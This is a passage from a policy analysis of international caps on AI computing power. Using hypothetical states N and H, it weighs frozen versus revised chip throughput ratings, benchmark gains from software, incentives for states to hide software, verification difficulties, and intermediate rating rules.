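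Nvidia's record shows that this reversal is plausible. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, compare versions of Nvidia's training software from January to December 2024. When the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was trained on 128 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, MFU rose from 34% to 54%. They put the throughput gain at 57% and credit better kernels and communication software that took up less of each chip. In 8-bit arithmetic, throughput rose by 34%. The tests used Nvidia's own cluster and scripts, so the figures show what Nvidia's experts could achieve.

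These gains came in the H100's second year of large-scale use, so a chip can still improve a lot after its first year. The improvement later slowed. On Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, Patel and Nishball found only a slight increase between November 2024 and April 2025.

By August 2025, next-generation GB200 racks were available, but nobody had yet completed a large training run on them. Immature software and unreliable hardware had held up even the leading laboratories. If the parties had fixed the GB200's training rating at that point, later software would probably have raised its throughput well above the rating.

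Nvidia reports a gain of this kind on the GB300, where six months of updates to its Megatron Core software made the same rack 1.5 times as fast at training DeepSeek-V3. Throughput with JAX, an alternative framework, rose almost tenfold over six months to 1,025 TFLOP/s per chip, still below Megatron Core's 1,648. These gains imply starting figures of about 100 TFLOP/s per chip with JAX and 1,100 with Megatron Core. If inspectors had set a frozen rating using JAX at the start, N could have raised its throughput elevenfold at once by switching to Megatron Core.

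### Gains on both sides and absolute limits

If both fleets gain by the same percentage, the conversion ratio stays the same, but both do more work. With a 50% gain on each side, N and H would each go from 400 to 600 exaFLOP/s without adding a chip. An agreement meant to keep the two sides equal would still do so, but a limit on the world's total computing power would in effect have risen by 50%.

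Re-rating doesn't prevent this if the unit is whatever N's chip delivers at the time. To keep an absolute limit, the parties would have to define one N-equivalent as a fixed amount of delivered throughput, such as 400 TFLOP/s. The table applies each rule to the original example after three years, with totals in exaFLOP/s.

| Rule | N's chips | H's chips | N's total | H's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
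| Position at signature | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Frozen rating | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 440 | 680 | 1,120 |
| Re-rating against N's current chip | 1,000,000 | 1,618,000 | 440 | 440 | 880 |
| Re-rating against a fixed 400 TFLOP/s | 909,000 | 1,471,000 | 400 | 400 | 800 |

Combined computing power rises by 40% under the freeze, by 10% under re-rating against N's current chip, and not at all under a fixed unit. The fixed unit also requires N to retire about 91,000 chips, whereas under the other two rules N can keep all its original chips.

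One option in *How to Catch a GPU* is a threshold in total operations, which does not loosen when utilization improves. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations permits the same amount of arithmetic in each run, however quickly the chips do it. But better software lets a developer finish a permitted run sooner and start another, so parties worried about the number of runs would still need a limit on speed or on chips.

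### Measured gains in place of assumed ones

Results based on published gains vary widely, and in some of them N improves faster. AMD, like Huawei, has less mature software, so its chips are a useful second case. AMD (2026) reports that training on the MI355X became 19% faster for Llama 2 70B and 13% faster for Llama 3.1 8B over seven months. Some of this may come from lower precision, because AMD introduced a 4-bit training method in the same benchmark round. For the older MI300X, AMD claims an average threefold gain in training between versions 6 and 7 of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA.

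The table keeps the starting ratio of 0.40 and the cap of 1,000,000 N-equivalents, so H may hold 2.5 million chips at signing in every row. All the gains are for training.

| Gain on H's chip | Gain on N's chip | H's total relative to N's if frozen | Chips H may hold if re-rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, MiniCPM5-1B: 1.15 | H100, same model: 1.05 | 1.10 | 2.28 million |
| Ascend 910B, *Pangu Ultra MoE*: 1.59 | H100 during 2024: 1.57 | 1.01 | 2.47 million |
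| Ascend 910C, *SLAI T-Rex*: 2.93 | H100 during 2024: 1.57 | 1.87 | 1.34 million |
| AMD MI300X, ROCm 6 to 7: 3.0 | H100 during 2024: 1.57 | 1.91 | 1.31 million |
| AMD MI355X, seven months: 1.19 | GB300, six months: 1.5 | 0.79 | 3.15 million |
| Ascend 910, MiniCPM5-1B: 1.15 | GB300, six months: 1.5 | 0.77 | 3.26 million |

Only the top row compares both chips on the same model with the same kind of tuning, and there H gains 10%. The other rows combine different models, periods and starting software, so they show a range of possible outcomes, not forecasts. The factor of 2.93, which compares default with expert tuning, is especially doubtful as a gain over time. It would raise H's chip from the example's 20% utilization to 59%, far above the 34% that the Shenzhen team reached.

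The two sides' gains almost cancel in the second row, although the Pangu team's improvement looks large by itself. In the bottom two rows, re-rating would let H add between 650,000 and 760,000 chips. The extra allowance would help H only if it could make or buy the chips, while N could use its faster software immediately.

Throughput can change far more for inference on a newly released model. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, throughput on Nvidia's B200 rose about 1.7-fold in six weeks, according to Shan and colleagues, while AMD's MI355X became more than 100 times as fast in less than four weeks. If the parties had frozen both ratings on the day of the model's release, the MI355X's throughput relative to the B200's would soon have been around 60 times what the agreement assumed. A rating made a month later would already have included that gain.

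Nvidia's newer chips also improved quickly on this model. Shan and colleagues report a threefold gain on the B300 in less than a week. On the GB300, throughput rose fivefold between April and June 2026, from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per chip, according to PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*. Both GB300 figures are for about 50 tokens per second per user, but only the later test used multi-token prediction.

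Negotiators would find it hard to predict which side would gain from freezing the ratings. Even the order of two chips can change quickly. SemiAnalysis saw the ranking of the MI355X and B200 change within a week.

### Positions each government could take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals for governing computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation. The positions here are inferred from each side's interests, and governments have not announced them.

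Under a cap, a government in H's position would probably want frozen ratings. Its best argument is that it bought 2,500,000 chips in good faith, and re-rating would make it retire a third of them because its engineers had improved the software. It also needs to know how many chips it may run before it commits money to data centers that take years to build. If the unit is N's current chip, only H ever has to remove chips from the fleet it had when the agreement was signed.

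N can reply that the parties agreed to equal computing power, and that a freeze would let H pull 55% ahead without breaking any rule. Re-rating could also benefit H, which could add chips if N's software improved faster. N could answer H's complaint about unequal sacrifice by accepting a fixed unit and retiring 91,000 chips of its own.

If the agreement is meant to keep the two sides equal for several years, N has the better case, because H's lead would keep growing under a freeze. H's case is stronger if the agreement lasts only a year. In the example, H would end the year 19% ahead, which the parties might accept to avoid a dispute over 405,000 chips. They could then measure the chips again before signing a new agreement.

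N might also propose a frozen rating based on peak throughput. Each H chip would count as 0.8 of an N chip, so H could hold only 1,250,000 chips. H's fleet would deliver half as much throughput as N's at signing and 77% as much after three years. N could defend this as a precaution against H's future software, but H would have to accept a large initial disadvantage in return for gains that might never come.

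If the ratings set payments for H's surrendered chips, the two governments would probably swap positions. H would argue for re-rating because a chip's value includes the work it will do with better software. N could answer that it should pay only for what the chips do on the day it receives them, since H can still use its new software on the chips it keeps. N's argument is reasonable for an immediate exchange but much weaker for one made three years later at the original ratio, because H's chips deliver more by then.

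N would also have reason to prefer a freeze if it were about to deploy a new generation of chips. H could then demand re-rating, using the same equality argument that N would have used against it. If neither government could tell whose software would improve faster, and each feared falling behind more than it valued a lead, both might choose re-rating. Each would give up the chance of a lead in return for protection against falling behind.

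Neither government would have much reason to complain if both fleets became faster at the same rate. Objections would more likely come from other states, or from officials concerned mainly with dangerous AI rather than the balance between N and H. They would want a fixed unit, even though it would require both sides to retire chips.

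## Incentives, verification and intermediate designs

The example of states N and H assumed that inspectors could measure each chip's actual throughput, but each side would choose which software to show them. Under a cap, a side has reason to hide good software until its chips are rated if the ratings will then be frozen, and for as long as the agreement lasts if the chips are periodically re-rated. No such agreement exists, so nobody has seen a government do either. The predictions below rest on the arithmetic of a cap and on economists' work on production targets.

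### Holding back software before a freeze

Suppose H's engineers have software that gets 160 TFLOP/s out of each chip, but H shows the inspectors an older version that gets 128. N's chip delivers 400, so the parties rate H's chip at 0.32 instead of 0.40. Under a cap of 1,000,000 N-equivalents, H may then hold 3,125,000 chips instead of 2,500,000. After signing, H can use the better software openly. If it can obtain the extra 625,000 chips, its full fleet delivers 500 exaFLOP/s, 25% more than N's 400.

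N can do the same. If it hides a fifth of its throughput, its chip tests at 320 TFLOP/s and the ratio becomes 0.50. N still holds 1,000,000 chips, because its chip is the unit, but H is now allowed only 2,000,000, which deliver 320 exaFLOP/s. If both sides hid the same share, the ratio would be correct. Neither could rely on that, so each would have reason to hide at least as much as it suspected the other of hiding.

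H loses little by hiding software if the test uses public releases, since its laboratories can run the better version privately in the meantime. A low score on a new chip or model is also easy to explain away. According to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, a comparison on March 1, 2026, would have put AMD's MI355X ten times behind Nvidia's B200. Data from 25 days later put it close to a single B200 server. An inspector testing on March 1 would have had trouble telling whether better software was hidden or not yet written.

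The parties could agree to reopen a rating if much faster software appeared within, say, a year of signing. H would then have to hide the software for longer, which becomes harder as more engineers use it. But H would also have a reason to delay new improvements until the year was over.

If the rating instead sets what H receives for surrendered chips, H wants a high score. H would publish its best software before the test and tune it for the test workload, even if the tuning did little for ordinary users.

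### The ratchet effect under periodic re-rating

Soviet factory managers faced a similar problem. Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one in later years, which weakened the manager's reason to produce more. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models it as a choice over several periods, in which an enterprise weighs the reward for better results now against harder targets later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole's *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985) shows that firms may underproduce to avoid harder targets when the planner cannot commit in advance to how it will revise them.

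Under a cap with re-rating, a chip's measured throughput plays the part of the factory's output. Suppose H's fleet fills its cap and new software makes every chip faster by a fraction g. Inspectors detect a share s of the gain and re-rate the chips accordingly. If N's chips stay the same, then:

H's total after re-rating / H's total before the update = (1 + g) / (1 + s × g)

If inspectors miss a 50% gain entirely, H's total rises by 50%. If they detect half of the gain, the total rises by 20%, and if they detect all of it, the total doesn't rise. H therefore benefits from keeping s low.

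Faster software also has commercial value, a factor missing from the simple Soviet case. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX*, treat cost per million tokens as what customers care about most. Without re-rating, software that gets 50% more tokens from the same chips cuts that cost by a third. With full re-rating, H would have to idle a third of its chips and would produce only as many tokens as before. Chen and colleagues put data-center rent and electricity at less than 20% of the cost of owning a GPU, so idling a third of the chips would save less than 7%. The saving would grow later, when H replaced its worn-out chips with fewer new ones. Re-rating therefore reduces the commercial reward for better software in the first years but does not remove it.

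An individual company, by contrast, has almost the full incentive to write better software, but also a strong incentive not to share it. Suppose a laboratory owns 5% of H's chips and makes them 50% faster with private software. If inspectors found out and raised the average rating by 2.5% to match, H would have to idle about 2.4% of its chips. If H spread the cut evenly, the laboratory would still do about 46% more work than before. If the laboratory published the software and every owner installed it, the next re-rating would idle a third of all chips, and the laboratory would do no more work than it did originally.

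Huawei, as H's chipmaker, would have mixed motives. Better software might reduce the number of chips its home market is allowed to hold, but it would also help Huawei win customers from rival chipmakers and sell outside the cap. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Competition in the labor market almost eliminated the ratchet effect, which was otherwise substantial. The comparison is only partial, since a company can look for other customers but a state cannot take its chips to a rival agreement. Competition would probably keep companies improving their software, but their government would still have reason to discourage publication.

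If H does hide its gains, test results become less informative. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) show that agents of different ability tend to perform alike when a principal (here, the inspectors) updates the terms after seeing the first results. A state with excellent private software could therefore submit the same score as one with mediocre software. But Laffont and Tirole's model has one observed measure of performance, while inspectors could also study published code and outside benchmarks.

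The size of the ratchet effect is uncertain even in ordinary business, and there is no data on it for chips. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) argue in *The Ratchet Effect* that the statistical tests in earlier studies could detect the effect where none existed.

### What inspectors would have to check

A re-rating requires the parties to agree on the workload, the software version and who runs the test. Small omissions can start a dispute. While preparing the first version of its InferenceX benchmark, SemiAnalysis had not specified whether a chip could do a warm-up run, in which the software compiles some of its kernels before timing starts. Nvidia included one for DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues report that AMD noticed late in the preparations and asked whether this was allowed. The companies and SemiAnalysis agreed to ban warm-ups and make the test up to five times as long. If a similar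 gap in a treaty's test rules raised H's score by 5%, from 0.40 to 0.42, H's allowance would fall by about 119,000 chips.

The choice of software version can matter more than the wording of the test. AMD long ran its InferenceX tests on private software images, and Patel and colleagues warn against comparing those runs directly with results from after about January 2026. In one chart for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, AMD marks its results as unofficial because they depend on code it had submitted but the project had not yet accepted. An inspector would have to decide whether such code counts. If it does not, a party could keep its best code from counting by leaving it permanently awaiting acceptance.

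Under a cap, the chip's owner is the worst party to run the test because it benefits from a low score. N's engineers have the opposite interest, since a higher score for H's chip reduces H's allowance. The parties could let each side tune the other's chips and use the better of the two results. Huawei's decision to open CANN's source code has made this more practical. But most experienced Ascend programmers work in China, and H might object that N would learn too much about its hardware. If the rating instead sets a payment for surrendered chips, the owner has reason to tune them well, and the buyer should check that the test is fair.

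Existing and proposed systems for counting computing power largely avoid measuring software. China's national statistics convert all capacity to theoretical peak throughput in 32-bit arithmetic, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Operators report quarterly, inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms at random, and provincial authorities check electricity and network meters. These methods could help confirm how many chips H has, but not how fast its software is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates a cloud customer's computing as peak throughput times utilization, active time and number of chips. A provider that cannot measure utilization may use a default figure. If an agreement used the same default for both sides, it would cancel out of the ratio between them, and the agreement would in effect be using peak ratings.

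Private software would be the hardest thing to check. Good evidence suggests that companies use fast software before they publish it. According to TechNode, DeepInfer was already handling substantial traffic on Ascend 950 hardware when DeepSeek released it. AMD's MI325X became slower when SemiAnalysis moved from AMD's own version of vLLM to the official public release. No outside test appears to have measured how far the internal software of the leading American laboratories outperforms public software, so the size of that gap is unknown.

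Open-source releases make part of the gain visible. Once DeepSeek publishes its code, an inspector with the right hardware can run it, and the result is a lower limit on what H can do. In the formula above, publication raises s. The owner still chooses when to publish and what to leave out, as DeepSeek did with its cache system and load balancing. Relying on public code for re-rating would also give H's government a reason to ask its companies to stop releasing code.

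Inspectors might gain access to private training software for a purpose other than rating chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require developers to submit all their training code before any run above 10²² operations. Inspectors could time that code on a standard set of chips, which would reveal unreleased software improvements. This method would miss inference software and expose trade secrets. The drafters accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

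Counting operations as chips perform them could make ratings unnecessary for some purposes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure processors that would attach a record of the computation used to each intermediate result. Inspectors could add up these records to find the total computation used to produce a finished model. A laboratory that secretly ran faster software would use up its computing allowance sooner. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists such hardware among the mechanisms whose development must start early, and says most of the verification methods it covers will probably need years of research. For chips already in use, parties would probably have to rely on ratings for some time.

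### What revisions cost

Revising the ratings makes buying chips riskier. SemiAnalysis spreads the cost of a chip over four years. With yearly re-rating in the example, H could run all its chips in the first year, 84% in the second, 73% in the third and 65% in the fourth. A buyer that took a proportional share of the cuts would get about 80% of the years of use it expected from its chips, so the purchase price per year of use would rise by about a quarter. The buyer's total output would not fall, because the remaining chips would be faster. But a company that had borrowed against the growth it expected from better software would lose most of that growth.

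An order to idle chips also affects people who have broken no rule. *How to Catch a GPU* describes powering off hardware that inspectors cannot verify and continuously checking that it stays off. The same method could work for surplus chips, but the paper leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. H would have to decide which companies lose chips and whether to compensate them. Owners would rather store idle chips than scrap them, in case N's software improved and a later revision allowed them back into use. H could then switch the stored chips on quickly if the agreement collapsed.

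Some proposals already call for frequent revisions to the limits, but not to the ratings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits, and that regulators be able to act quickly, because algorithms are improving. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. But lowering the limit does not correct the ratio between N's chips and H's. The same panel could re-rate chips, but H might then face a lower limit and a higher rating in the same year and would find it hard to tell which decision had restricted it more.

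### Rules between a freeze and full re-rating

Parties could choose rules that limit how far the ratio drifts without reopening every rating each year. No agreement has yet applied any of these rules to AI chips. The table shows how they would affect N and H three years after signing. It assumes that H can fill its allowance and that tests are honest, except for the hidden software in the row on the best public result.

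| Rule | Assumption | Chips H may hold | H's total relative to N's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Ratio stays at 0.40 | 2,500,000 | 1.55 |
| Installed chips keep their rating | H has not yet replaced any chips | 2,500,000 | 1.55 |
| Best public result | H's chip reaches 30% utilization with public software and 34% with private software | 1,833,000 | 1.13 |
| Rising schedule | Ratio rises by 0.05 each year | 1,818,000 | 1.12 |
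| 20% band | Inspectors measure continuously | 1,736,000 | 1.07 |
| Ratings that can only rise | Yearly tests | 1,618,000 | 1.00 |
| Full re-rating | Yearly tests | 1,618,000 | 1.00 |
| Ceiling rating | Ceilings of 45% for H's chip and 50% for N's | 1,389,000 | 0.86 |

Under a **rising schedule**, the parties write future ratios into the agreement, such as 0.40 in the first year, 0.45 in the second, 0.50 in the third and 0.55 in the fourth. Buyers know in advance how many chips they can run. H keeps the full benefit of any improvement beyond the schedule, so it has no reason to hide software after signing. The schedule addresses the problem Freixas and colleagues studied, because the parties commit to the revisions before they see the results.

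The schedule favors whichever side does better than the forecast. If H's utilization stayed at 20% while N's rose to 44%, H would deliver only two thirds as much as N by the start of the fourth year. Negotiators would also argue over the forecast, and H would know more than N about its own upcoming software. Published gains on Ascend chips range from 1.15 to 2.93 times, so each side could find evidence for the schedule it wanted.

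Under a ceiling rating, the parties rate each chip at the highest throughput its hardware could reach in practice, whatever software it runs today. Better software can then raise a chip's throughput above its rating only if the parties set the ceiling too low.

Under a cap, this rule favors N, because H would start with 56% of N's throughput and reach only 86% after three years. But H would have a strong reason to improve its software and little reason to hide the improvements once the rating was set. The rule's main weakness is that H's ceiling is hard to estimate. The best results on Ascend chips range from 30% on a very large model to 46% on a small one. If N's ceiling is 50%, H would be allowed about 2,083,000 chips using the first figure and 1,359,000 using the second, a difference of almost 725,000. Compensation or technical help could make the rule more acceptable to H, but N might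 not want to speed up its rival's chips.

Under a **band**, the parties leave the rating alone until the measured ratio has moved by more than an agreed percentage, then reset it to the new value. With a 20% band, N and H would revise the ratio twice in three years, after about 12 and 28 months, and H would never be more than 20% ahead. The rule slightly favors the side that improves faster, because that side keeps any gain within the band.

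The band works less well when software improves quickly. Suppose one side's chip doubles its throughput at a steady rate over two months and then stops improving, while the other side's throughput stays the same. The throughput of AMD's MI355X on DeepSeek-R1 rose by up to that much between December 2025 and January 2026. The table compares the band with a yearly test for this case and for a mature chip like Nvidia's H200, whose throughput on the same model stayed flat for four months.

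| Case | 20% band | Yearly re-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput doubles in two months, then stays flat | Three revisions, about 16 days apart | One revision, up to a year late |
| Throughput stays flat | No revision | One test, no change |

If the doubling began just after a yearly test, the chips would do twice their rated work for the ten months before the next test and average 1.9 times their rated work over the year. If the doubling ended just before the next test, the average would be only 1.07 times. A party that controlled the release date would therefore release the software just after a test. The band would prevent a gap this large only if inspectors could measure and agree on a new rating within 16 days. If this took them a month, throughput would rise by 41% before the first correction.

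When software has not changed performance, the band avoids an unnecessary revision, but only if the measurements are consistent. Two cloud companies running the same MLPerf test on the same type of Nvidia chip got results 45% apart, so a change of tester could trigger a revision even if the software stayed the same. H could also hide just enough of its software improvements to keep its measured gain at 19%.

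In one design, inspectors record each chip's highest verified throughput in a fixed unit as its rating and never lower it. A party then gains nothing from running a later test badly, and a faulty software release, like the one that slowed the MI325X, does not reduce the chip's rating. If both sides test honestly, this rule gives the same result as ordinary re-rating in the example. By contrast, START I allowed a party to lower the number of warheads attributed to its missiles but not to raise it.

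The rule tends to hurt whoever owns many old chips. Nvidia's Hopper chips perform poorly on some of the newest models, but they would keep their ratings from older ones. A mistaken high score would also be permanent. Since H could never undo an increase, it would have even more reason to hide good results than under ordinary re-rating. The parties would need exceptions for proven errors and changes of test workload.

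**The best publicly demonstrated result.** The rating is the highest throughput that anyone has shown on the agreed workload and that inspectors can reproduce. H can no longer keep its rating low by submitting poor results, because researchers elsewhere can publish better ones. N might pay engineers to speed up H's chips. H would then have to idle some chips, but it would get the faster software for free.

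This rule favors the side with better private software. In the example, H's public software reaches 30% utilization and its private software 34%, which gives H a 13% lead. The rule can also overrate the chips of ordinary owners, who may lack the skill or the network to match a record. Companies that now release their code might respond by keeping it private, which would be the most damaging response because inspectors would lose their best evidence.

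Under separate treatment of installed chips, chips already in use keep their old rating after a revision, and only new ones get the revised rating. This rule appeals to H and to companies that own many chips because nobody has to idle chips bought lawfully. If H retired 100,000 old chips, it would free 40,000 N-equivalents, enough to install about 65,000 new chips of the same type at the revised ratio of 0.618.

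The correction takes as long as replacing the fleet. If software did not change again, H would still be 27% ahead of N after replacing half of its original chips. Owners would rush to install chips before each revision and keep old ones running longer. Inspectors would also have to know when each chip entered service, because identical chips installed before and after a revision would count differently. Several proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include a registry of chip locations, which could also record installation dates. Keeping old and new chips at separate sites, as START I did with missiles with different numbers of warheads, would make the count easier to check.
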